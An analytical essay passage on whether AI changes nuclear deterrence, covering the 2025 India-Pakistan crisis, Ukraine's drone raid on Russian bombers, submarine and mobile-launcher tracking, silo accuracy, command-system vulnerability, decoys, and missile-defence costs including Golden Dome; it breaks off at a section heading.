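The crisis is better evidence about cheap, uncrewed attack than about AI, which played at most a supporting part. An Indian general said later in 2025 that AI software had helped the army combine intelligence and identify targets, but nobody outside the Indian armed forces can check how much difference it made. Cruise missiles, long-range air-to-air missiles and air defences did the most to change the fighting, and they would have worked without recent advances in AI.

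#### Deniable attacks

A state may expect to escape retaliation if nobody can prove it was responsible for an attack. AI could make deniable attacks easier, since a drone that navigates on its own needs no radio link that investigators could trace, and a crash leaves no pilot to interrogate. In the model, deniability lowers the chances of both a conventional and a nuclear response.

The crisis of 2025 suggests that this protection is weaker than it looks. India published little evidence linking Pakistan to the group it held responsible for the Pahalgam killings. The Stimson Center reports that most foreign governments accepted India's conclusion anyway because of Pakistan's record of supporting militants. India attacked Pakistan fifteen days after the killings. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* warns that this shift in India's favour may increase the political pressure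 to react hastily next time. A government with a bad reputation may therefore be punished for attacks it did not order, and AI-guided drones of unknown origin would give its enemies more occasions to blame it.

#### Less time to stop

The United States had a major part in ending the fighting, especially in its last hours, and the ceasefire came through a hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. Mediation and hotline talks both take time. If AI had compressed the four days of fighting into one, the same strikes might have happened before diplomats could intervene.

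Horowitz writes that a government whose opponent acts much faster may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it will have no chance to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It could loosen its control over them in advance, for example by letting field commanders decide whether to use them. Hurried leaders are also more likely to rely on snap judgement.

Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Nuclear war plans already assume that conventional fighting has gone badly and time is short, so a fast defeat would not by itself undermine deterrence. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation. His objections are convincing for a country like the United States, which has many ways to retaliate, but less so for one that expects an attack to kill its leaders in the first hour.

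### Forces with two jobs

The same satellite can warn of conventional and nuclear missiles, and the same bomber can carry either kind of weapon. Strategists call this overlap *entanglement*. An attacker trying only to win a conventional battle may damage its opponent's nuclear forces, and the opponent may mistake the damage for the start of a nuclear first strike. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, made this argument about command systems in 2018. Horowitz doubts that fast conventional wars must turn nuclear, but he accepts that shared command systems complicate his case.

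In May 2025, for example, India struck Pakistani air bases including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India may have wanted only to hit an air base, but Pakistani officers had to consider whether the strike also threatened their ability to retaliate.

#### Ukraine's strike on the bombers

Three weeks later Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force directly. On 1 June 2025 its security service, the SBU, launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to air bases deep inside Russia. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones hit long-range bombers of types that Russia had been using to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. Some of these types can also carry nuclear weapons. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated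 that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those.

Human pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the SBU, some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route to their targets. The attack therefore involved more AI than the fighting in South Asia, but it depended mainly on smuggling, the phone network and bombers parked in the open. Better software would have mattered more if Russian jammers had cut the connection early.

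Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Since 2020 its published policy had listed attacks that disrupt the response of its nuclear forces as one of the conditions for nuclear use, and the strike fit that description more closely than almost any earlier attack. But Russia keeps most of its deployed nuclear warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit, so losing ten bombers did not put its ability to carry out a second strike in doubt.

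The strike fits the stability-instability paradox only in part. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot have restrained Russia, though other consequences of using nuclear weapons may have. Ukraine was also fighting for its survival, so in the model's terms its gain was far above 10, and it could rationally accept a risk that would have deterred a state with less at stake. India or China could not safely infer from the strike that a nuclear-armed rival would tolerate a similar raid by another nuclear power.

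Attacking other targets could be more dangerous than attacking bombers. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, which watches for ballistic missiles. A country that loses such a radar may not know whether an attack is coming, so its officers could become more nervous even though it has lost no weapons.

#### What AI adds to entanglement

Recognition software identifies a missile launcher by its appearance, which may not show whether the warhead is nuclear. If software produces hundreds of targets an hour, officers checking the list will have less time to ask whether a truck or radar also serves nuclear forces. AI could instead help them by flagging nuclear sites, if their government knows where those sites are and wants to avoid them. Rivals have reason to hide that information because it would also be useful for a first strike.

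McClafferty, drawing on a 2008 RAND study, describes *inadvertent escalation*, in which a state acts on purpose but does not realise that its opponent will see the action as crossing a line. Threats cannot prevent it because nobody has decided to escalate. If AI raises the risk of nuclear war in this way, that risk will not deter limited attacks as NATO's trip wire was meant to do. NATO made sure Moscow knew about the trip wire, whereas an attacker learns that a radar is entangled only after hitting it, if at all.

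### Whether the space for limited war is growing

The evidence so far suggests that uncrewed weapons are widening the scope for limited war, and that AI is likely to widen it further by making those weapons cheaper and harder to jam. Uncrewed weapons let Pakistan attack air bases without risking pilots, and let Ukraine damage Russian bombers with drones that cost a tiny fraction of the bombers' price. Ukraine has since greatly expanded its drone campaign against the Russian interior, and Russia has still not used a nuclear weapon.

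That campaign is the most important newer case, though only one side in it has nuclear weapons. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, still cites the fighting of May 2025 as a rare instance of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. No two nuclear-armed states have fought each other while both relied heavily on AI in combat.

If fighting below the nuclear threshold does happen, it may well be at sea. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, conclude that the United States and China are more likely to fight a limited conventional war off the coasts of East Asia than the Cold War superpowers were to fight one in Europe. They add that such a war could escalate to limited nuclear use. Lin-Greenberg's results also apply most naturally at sea, because uncrewed ships and aircraft can destroy one another there far from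 any city.

The space for fighting below the nuclear threshold is narrower where AI affects nuclear forces or leaves governments too little time. A scheme by the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald helps to separate these dangers. It sorts nuclear crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. McClafferty uses it to classify the 2025 crisis.

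| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot control escalation |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentives to use nuclear weapons first** | Stability-instability: limited fighting seems safe | Brinkmanship: each side exploits the shared fear of losing control |
| **Strong incentives to use nuclear weapons first** | Staircase: leaders climb step by step, on purpose | Firestorm: the most dangerous combination |

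Cheap drones alone leave a crisis in the stability-instability model, where McClafferty's interviewees placed the fighting of 2025. Faster operations would move it towards the brinkmanship model, in which a sensible government should be more reluctant to start a fight. AI that could locate a rival's missiles would move it towards the staircase or firestorm model, because the rival might use its weapons rather than lose them.

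Horowitz expects governments that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer dangerous risks with AI. But that trust also makes small attacks between nuclear rivals seem unlikely to escalate. The pairs of states least likely to misuse AI in their nuclear forces may therefore be the most willing to use it in border fighting.

A government that suffers many cheap attacks could do what NATO did and deliberately make escalation more likely. Perry World House reports that in August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on limited options that it could rationally use and that might keep escalation under control. Such options are meant to make a nuclear threat more credible. They would discourage some limited attacks but make those that still happened more dangerous.

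Leaders cannot judge from past restraint how much risk of nuclear war they are taking. In the model, whether a state attacks depends on whether that risk is 0.02 or 0.06 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the risk in a crisis was below 0.06 per cent, a government would need to have seen about 5,000 comparable crises end without nuclear war. India and Pakistan have had fewer than ten major crises since their nuclear tests of 1998.

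## Whether AI can find and destroy retaliatory forces

Leaders would have much less to fear from escalation if they could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike. This is the main route by which AI might undo the nuclear revolution, because it would remove the secure second strike on which Jervis's argument depends. The case that AI could do this has four premises:

- Software can combine data from many sensors well enough to locate missile submarines and mobile launchers.
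- It can keep track of them until weapons reach them.
- Accurate weapons can destroy the missiles in silos.
- The attacker can disrupt command systems, so that surviving forces do not receive an order to fire in time.

All four conditions have to hold within about the same hour, because a rival that notices an attack on its silos can order its submarines to retaliate. Missile defences might intercept the surviving missiles, but only if the strike had left very few.

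Part of this case predates recent progress in AI. Governments protect their nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. According to an abstract from King's College London, Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have undercut hardening and remote sensing has undercut hiding. Pimpale (2026) goes further in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible.

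### What software gains by combining sensors

Suppose that a radar satellite mistakes one ordinary lorry in 1,000 for a missile launcher, and that a receiver listening for radio signals does so equally often. If their errors are unrelated, software that reports a launcher only when both sensors detect one will wrongly report only one lorry in a million. But it will also miss more real launchers. If each sensor recognises 80 per cent of them, the software will report only 64 per cent.

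Bracken compares military tracking with the apps that American car insurers offer customers in return for a discount. The apps record speed, routes and braking, and the insurer can work out from the pattern whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence agency could learn a missile brigade's habits in a similar way. However, the comparison makes the agency's task look easier than it is, because the driver has agreed to carry the tracker. A missile crew can leave its phones at the base and keep its radio off.

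AI is nevertheless well suited to this work. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably collects far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training recognition software.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar detects noise from machinery and propellers without revealing the listener. Active sonar sends a pulse and picks up the echo, but Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a submarine can generally detect the pulse from much farther than the sonar can detect the submarine. Submarines have become so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

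A missile submarine's steel hull, about 170 metres long, distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but only sensors close by can detect this. Radar satellites can sometimes detect traces of a submarine's wake on the surface, but Stefanick found no evidence that they can do so reliably when the submarine is deep and moving slowly.

False alarms are a serious problem in any large search. Sonar software may have to classify sounds as submarine or noise millions of times an hour. At a million classifications an hour, a program with one false alarm in 100,000 would produce ten false alarms every hour. If better AI cut that rate tenfold, it would still produce 24 a day, when the rival might have only ten missile submarines. Operators can reduce the number by making the software less sensitive, but it will miss the faintest submarines.

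The submarine's movement adds to the difficulty. A navy can search for a stationary object by sweeping the sea in parallel strips, and will have covered the whole area after some time T. A moving submarine may enter a strip that the searchers have already swept. The standard formula for a random search gives the probability of having detected it after time t as

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

After time T the probability is only 63 per cent, and it takes three times as long to reach 95 per cent.

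American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Suppose that they use 20 million, and that 100 underwater drones each search a strip 20 kilometres wide at 20 kilometres an hour, which is a generous assumption. The drones could then search an area that size in about 21 days, but if they searched at random, they would need about two months to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a particular submarine. If AI doubled the range of their sonar, they would need about one month. The attacker would also have to track each submarine after detecting it, because a submarine detected in the second week could be far away by the fourth.

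Horowitz doubts that drones could find submarines, because drones are small, have little power, and cannot easily communicate underwater. Even watching the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines have to use would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

An attacker who attached a beacon to a submarine would not need to search for it. But Stefanick notes that the beacon's signal would have to be so strong that the submarine's own side could detect it too, and the attacker would first have to reach the submarine in or near a guarded port.

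China and Russia cannot rely on the size of the ocean to hide their submarines, because American allies are close to their submarine bases. They keep their submarines in *bastions*, areas near home that they protect with aircraft, ships and mines. A bastion leaves less area to search, but the searchers have to survive those defenses. Stefanick argues that new sensors will help the bastion's owner more than the intruder, since they are far easier to install and maintain near home. The United States also has fewer submarines to send, with 50 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

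Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, assessed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve submarine detection, and he called the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) was more pessimistic, warning that submarines might find it impossible to avoid detection. Sanchez's later assessment deserves more weight, and Stefanick independently reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years.

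Both judge technologies that engineers can already describe. Jervis, too, thought Soviet submarines were safe during years when the United States was trailing them. But the Soviet submarines were noisy, and Chinese submarines have become quieter. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding Chinese submarines when a crisis began.

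### Mobile launchers

A missile launcher on land is easier to see than a submarine, but it can hide under a bridge or in a tunnel and move at night or under cloud. Finding it reveals its position at only one moment. Horowitz points out that the attacker then has to pass that position to a weapon and fire, while the launcher can keep driving.

If the launcher travels at 30 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, after ten minutes it is somewhere in a circle of 79 square kilometres. After thirty minutes the circle covers 707 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the time. Doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area, which is why faster trucks are a cheap countermeasure.

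In a RAND Corporation study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) modeled sensors, flight times and blast to estimate how many warheads an attack on mobile missile launchers would need. Even if the attacker knew where a launcher was when it fired its own missiles from submarines, the launcher could move during their ten-minute flight. The attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to cover everywhere the launcher could have reached. An attack on 100 launchers would therefore need 300 of the larger warheads, and 200 convincing decoys would raise that to 900.

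AI can greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search, but it cannot make a ballistic missile arrive sooner. Geist and Lohn found that an attacker would need substantially fewer warheads only if the weapons had extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of their flight or were fired from nearby. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might then be enough to destroy each launcher, and with a flight of only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work. The opportunity for such an attack might last only minutes, so the attacker would feel pressure to take it.

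The Ukrainian raid on Russian bombers in June 2025 showed that ordinary trucks can carry weapons close to their targets. But the locations of the airfields were known, whereas a mobile missile launcher on patrol could be hidden in any of many forests. Geist and Lohn hoped that governments might agree not to station weapons of this kind near each other's mobile missiles. The raid makes such an agreement harder to imagine, because inspectors cannot search every truck, even if they can count missile batteries.

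### Silos and smaller warheads

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so its success depends mainly on accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the *circular error probable* (CEP), the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead can destroy a silo within a radius R, the probability that one working warhead succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose that the lethal radius, R, is 300 metres. American intelligence expected the new Soviet missiles of the late 1970s to have a circular error probable (CEP) of about 250 metres, which would give each warhead a 63 per cent chance of destroying its target. The Soviet planners' figure of about 375 metres gives a 36 per cent chance. With a CEP of 125 metres, the chance rises to 98 per cent.

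Greater accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads. The destructive radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so an attacker who halves the CEP could use one-eighth of the yield and keep the same chance of success. A small warhead that explodes high enough above the ground kills fewer people nearby and produces much less fallout.

Lieber and Press (2016) ask how deterrence will work "when nuclear use does not automatically imply suicide and mass slaughter". A president might be more willing to order a strike that would kill thousands of civilians than one that would kill millions. But smaller warheads reduce the suffering only in the country under attack. If a single submarine escapes, the attacker's cities are as exposed to retaliation as before.

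AI could make weapons more accurate by steering them in their last seconds of flight, perhaps enough for a conventional warhead to destroy a silo. Geist and Lohn think this ability would be especially destabilising, because a threat to use conventional weapons is much easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war. The defender could still fire its silo-based missiles before the attacking weapons landed, if its warning system worked and its leaders trusted it.

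### Command systems

In August 2025, Winter-Levy and Lalwani considered in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* whether AI could help an attacker cut leaders off from their weapons. They thought AI might make it easier to track mobile command posts, attack warning satellites and break into networks.

But these systems have many parts. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some Chinese, Russian and American bunkers are at least 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them. Cutting off the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

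Cyberattack is the hardest part of the argument to assess, because governments keep the weaknesses and the defences secret. Some vulnerabilities almost certainly exist, and replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems may add more. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces are also racing to add AI tools to nuclear command.

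By 2026 the strongest AI models had become much better at exploiting flaws in ordinary software, so governments depend less on a few rare experts to attack a network. But tests of these models do not show that they could disable a nuclear command system. Evaluators usually test a model on programs it can examine and attack repeatedly, and they can check whether each attack worked. Someone attacking a nuclear network would have to stay inside it undetected, perhaps for months, and then make several different systems fail within the same few minutes. The defender can also use similar models to find the flaws first.

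Winter-Levy suggests that a successful cyberattack might delay retaliation and give the attacker more time to destroy launchers and submarines. This is more plausible than a permanent shutdown, but it is also very risky, because the attack could provoke retaliation. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that several nuclear-armed states have adopted plans that make heavier demands on their command systems, so less damage to those systems might now push them to escalate.

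### Decoys, false signatures and corrupted data

AI can also help the defender hide. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since argued that AI may make military deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

Simple decoys and camouflage still work. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and an army can build dummy launchers or hang nets over long stretches of road. In *US Submarine Force Should Be Silent No More*, Clark proposes putting noisemakers on underwater drones so that decoys and jamming overwhelm the relatively few Russian or Chinese forces available to hunt submarines. AI could make these tricks more convincing by coordinating them. If a dummy launcher looks real on satellite radar and also sends the right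 radio signals, the radar and the radio receiver will give the same false reading, and the attacker loses most of the benefit of combining them.

The defender can also attack the recognition software. Researchers have shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make a program misidentify an image. Geist and Lohn describe a slower method, *data poisoning*, in which the defender corrupts the examples the software learns from. The defender can do this without breaking into a computer. For example, a missile force that knows a rival is watching could always leave its bases by the same roads in peacetime, so that the rival's software learns that pattern, and then use different roads in a war.

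The attacker can also use AI to look for decoys, so deception may not always work. The defender still has two advantages: it knows where its real weapons are, and it only has to hide a few of them. But it usually does not know exactly what the rival's sensors can detect, and it cannot find out from the rival whether a deception has worked. Deception might therefore protect a state's submarines and launchers without making its leaders feel safe.

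### The arithmetic of destroying everything

Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and each outcome is independent of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.5 per cent chance against each submarine.

| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 submarines | All of 100 launchers |
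|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A single surviving submarine could do enormous damage. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If each had a yield of 100 kilotons, they would amount to about 43 equivalent megatons. That is about a tenth of the 400 that analysts associate with McNamara, but far more than Waltz thought necessary to deter anyone.

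The calculation assumes that successes and failures are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the whole attack relies on one recognition program, which has a 95 per cent chance of identifying every submarine correctly and a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about all of them. The chance of destroying all ten is then 95 per cent instead of 60, but in the other 5 per cent of cases all ten survive and can retaliate. If failures were independent, the chance of more than two submarines surviving would be only about 1 per cent.

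The average number of survivors is half a submarine in both cases, so correlation makes both complete success and complete failure more likely. It favours the attacker when all the submarines share a weakness, such as a pump that makes a recognisable sound. It can be disastrous for the attacker when all its weapons depend on the same software, because a defender that learns how to fool the software can fool every weapon. States with submarines, mobile launchers and bombers protect themselves against shared weaknesses, since one breakthrough is unlikely to expose all three.

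Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. In the interview, Winter-Levy describes an academic view that a first strike is pointless if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, gave the example of a strike that destroys 295 of a rival's 300 weapons. Such a strike would save many lives if war were already certain, but it would be a terrible choice for a government that could have avoided war, and most governments in a crisis do not know which situation they are in.

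### A strike that nobody can rehearse

An attacker could test parts of the system in peacetime by secretly tracking a rival's submarines for months, predicting where they were, and checking some of the predictions when the submarines returned to port. But good results might be misleading, because in a war the defender would presumably send more submarines to sea, jam sensors, attack satellites and use decoys that it had never shown before.

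Nobody can fully rehearse a strike on retaliatory forces, because practising against the real targets would look like the start of an attack. The same is true of malware. Its designers can test it on a model of the enemy's network, but the model is only as accurate as their knowledge of that secret system.

An attacker would also need an exceptionally good test record to be confident enough to strike. To be 95 per cent sure that its chance of success against each submarine was at least 99.5 per cent, it would need about 600 realistic trials without a failure. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to trust the system enough to fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, with no way to correct a mistake.

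This uncertainty is a strong safeguard against a deliberate, unprovoked attack but a weaker one in a crisis, because leaders who believe the enemy is about to strike may choose to attack with an untested plan rather than wait.

### From the RAND workshops to 2026

Geist and Lohn based their 2018 study on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040. They sorted the participants' views into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks were too difficult and the data too scarce for AI to matter much. "Alarmists" feared AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or at least seem to. "Subversionists" emphasised how easily an opponent could trick the software.

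Surprisingly, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track and target a rival's retaliatory forces, while a group that included a prominent AI researcher doubted it. Their doubt came from work in the researcher's field that had shown how vulnerable learning systems are to manipulation.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are closer to the sceptics. They expect deterrence to survive because an attacker must be nearly certain of success, and the defender can cheaply reduce that certainty with nets, decoys and faster trucks. They make an exception for a sudden leap in AI that outpaces every countermeasure.

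The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they apply different standards. Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask mainly whether AI could enable a state to disarm a rival. Geist and Lohn are more concerned with strategic stability, which AI could undermine merely by making a government doubt that it could retaliate, even if AI never enabled a state to disarm a rival.

AI itself has changed the most since 2018. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI might play parts of a military wargame better than people. In July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, leading technologists warned that they could be close to automating AI research. The Complacents' view that machines will lack the necessary intelligence is now hard to defend. Their point about data has held up better, since even a more capable program cannot identify a submarine from a sound that no sensor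 detected.

The remaining obstacles are therefore mostly physical. To use better AI against submarines, a state would need thousands of sensors in the water, and its rival might notice them. The state may already have the satellites and data it needs to find mobile launchers, so better software could matter sooner there. Russia and China have more reason to worry about their launchers than the United States has to worry about its submarines.

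### Fear of a capability that may not exist

Software improvements can be almost invisible. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States became much better at analysing data it already collects, other states might not know, but they also could not rule it out. A government in that position may prepare for the worst, as Soviet leaders did in the 1980s when they doubted their ability to retaliate.

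Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. A state that believes its launchers are vulnerable may build more warheads or feel pressure to use its missiles before it loses them. Workshop participants expected the danger to be greatest just after AI makes a new capability possible, before either side understands its limits.

Russia's choices before 2018 suggest that a country may change its nuclear forces for fear of being tracked, even without proof that anyone can find its mobile launchers. Moscow had planned to rely on mobile missiles and retire its large silo-based ones. Geist and Lohn think that fear of American tracking helped persuade it to invest instead in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which it might have to fire while an attack was still under way. Russia also developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant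 to cross an ocean by itself and destroy a coastal city. The evidence for these motives is indirect, and Russia was also worried about American missile defences.

Other protective measures also carry risks. A launcher that drives faster is more likely to crash. The government may have to give a crew more authority to fire if the crew keeps radio silence to avoid detection. LawAI expects states that fear losing their deterrent to take high-risk steps to preserve it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are especially concerned about India and Pakistan, which have fewer resources and less experience in managing nuclear forces than the United States and Russia.

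## Missile defence, production costs and the arms competition

A state that attacked its rival's nuclear forces and missed a few missiles could still protect itself if it could shoot them down, but no country can yet do this with any confidence. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years. But Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, point out that no American system has intercepted a warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack.

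Missile defence must meet a very high standard because one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The system protecting the American mainland has only 44 interceptors, and Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. If crews fired four at each warhead and every shot succeeded or failed independently, they would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping any one warhead. But 44 interceptors would be enough for only eleven warheads, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be 63 per cent. The real odds are worse because a decoy that fooled one interceptor would probably fool the other three.

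### The cost-exchange ratio and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The *cost-exchange ratio* is the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other spends. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. The other side must then spend ten dollars on defence for every dollar spent on missiles, so the side building missiles can win the competition by building more. After a first strike, the attacker needs the defence, because its victim is now launching the missiles.

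Interceptors have been the more expensive side of this exchange partly because of how a long-range missile flies. Its engines burn for three to five minutes, and then its warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. With no air to slow light objects down, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead, so the defence must either tell them apart or shoot at both. An interceptor that hits the missile while its engines are still burning avoids this problem, but it has to be close by, so it must be based in orbit to reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

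President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, eventually settled on Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would ram rising missiles. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, had said in 1985 that any defence must be cheaper to expand than the missiles it faced. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that Brilliant Pebbles met this condition.

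Their result depended heavily on allowing 600 seconds between the launch of a Soviet SS-18 missile and the release of its last warhead. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, put the true figure below 360 seconds, with the engines burning for about 245 to 264 seconds. The physicist Richard Garwin objected at the time that the Soviets could build a missile that burned for 100 seconds and weighed only 5 per cent more. Another study from 1990 estimated that small ground-launched weapons would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1 over undefended Pebbles.

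The US government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, partly because of its cost and partly because the Soviet Union had collapsed. The American Institute of Physics notes that several studies since 1983 have found space-based defences infeasible because of their size, cost and vulnerability to countermeasures.

### How many interceptors keep one in range

Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth continuously, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong place. Suppose that a missile's engines burn for T seconds, that the defence needs D seconds to detect the launch and fire, and that the interceptor travels at speed v. It can then reach a missile up to v(T − D) away. The area it covers grows with the square of that distance, so the number of satellites needed against n missiles launched together from one place is roughly proportional to

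n / [v²(T − D)²]

The American Physical Society made a more detailed calculation for two North Korean missiles. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds, and the newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for about 170.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors if they fire automatically | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| 10 Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
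| 1 Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic, since they assume that no interceptor fails and they leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

The last row suggests that AI could help a great deal without making any hardware cheaper. If software made the decision to fire, the constellation needed against ten Hwasong-18s would shrink by more than half. But Stein and colleagues warn that a system that leaves practically no time for a human decision might attack a peaceful space launch.

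The rival could also cancel the gain by building faster-burning missiles. Against the Hwasong-18, automatic interceptors have about 120 seconds to reach their target. Against Garwin's 100-second missile they would have about 50, and by the formula above the number of interceptors needed would rise from 16,000 to about 92,000.

The American Physical Society estimates that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy. That is $10 billion to $18 billion for each of the ten missiles they are meant to stop, while the other side could add another missile for about $20 million. The society rounds the cost ratio to 1,000 to 1. The estimate uses prices from 2012, and cheaper launches and hardware could reduce the total by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold reduction would still leave a ratio of around 100 to 1.

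The ratio is much better against slow missiles spread over a large area. Stein and colleagues estimate that a constellation against Russia's liquid-fuelled Sarmat might initially cost only $4 billion. However, they assume an unrealistically low price for each interceptor. Most warheads would also escape, because the interceptors might arrive after the missile had released them.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, which he later named Golden Dome. He said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and take three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). The general in charge, Michael Guetlein, now puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026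 that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

Guetlein says outside analysts have misunderstood the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on it, so the two figures may describe quite different systems. CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that these could engage only ten missiles at once, or one for every 780 interceptors. CBO also concluded that the system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

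In September 2026 Guetlein described a more modest first aim for the programme, which is to combine existing equipment by 2028 to protect against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that newer technologies are to follow by 2035 and that flight tests of space-based interceptors will begin in 2027. Guetlein has told Congress he will not put these interceptors into production if they prove unaffordable.

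Funding for Golden Dome is already a problem. In November 2026, Senate appropriators cut the administration's $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). That month, the programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money the government had already committed.

### Pimpale's argument

Pimpale argues that missile defence has failed because of its price, and that AI could change the price. His case has five steps:

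1. By the mid-2030s, AI automates most of the intellectual labour of designing and producing military hardware.
2. The hardware then costs about a tenth as much.
3. Only the country that leads in AI gets the saving.
4. Interceptors become cheaper than missiles, so the rival cannot protect its deterrent by building more missiles.
5. The leader can afford radar satellites, undersea drones and tens of thousands of interceptors at the same time, and uses them together to make a first strike possible.

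In the fourth step, Pimpale supposes that the interceptor's price falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. The cost ratio shifts from 10 to 1 against the defence to 10 to 1 in its favour. But this is a hundredfold fall, and the article's prediction is a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor only to the break-even price of $1 million. Starting from the American Physical Society's ratio of 1,000 to 1, even a hundredfold fall would leave the defence paying ten times as much as its rival.

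Pimpale reasonably replies that the interceptors would face only the missiles that survived a first strike. If the strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, a rival would have to build twenty more missiles to add one that the defence must stop. That would improve the ratio for the defence by a factor of twenty, from 10:1 to 1:2, although the state striking first would also have to pay for weapons to destroy the other nineteen. The defence is therefore affordable only if the first strike destroys nearly all of the rival's missiles, and the rival can make that harder by spending on submarines or other weapons that are hard to find.

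### Whether hardware would become ten times cheaper

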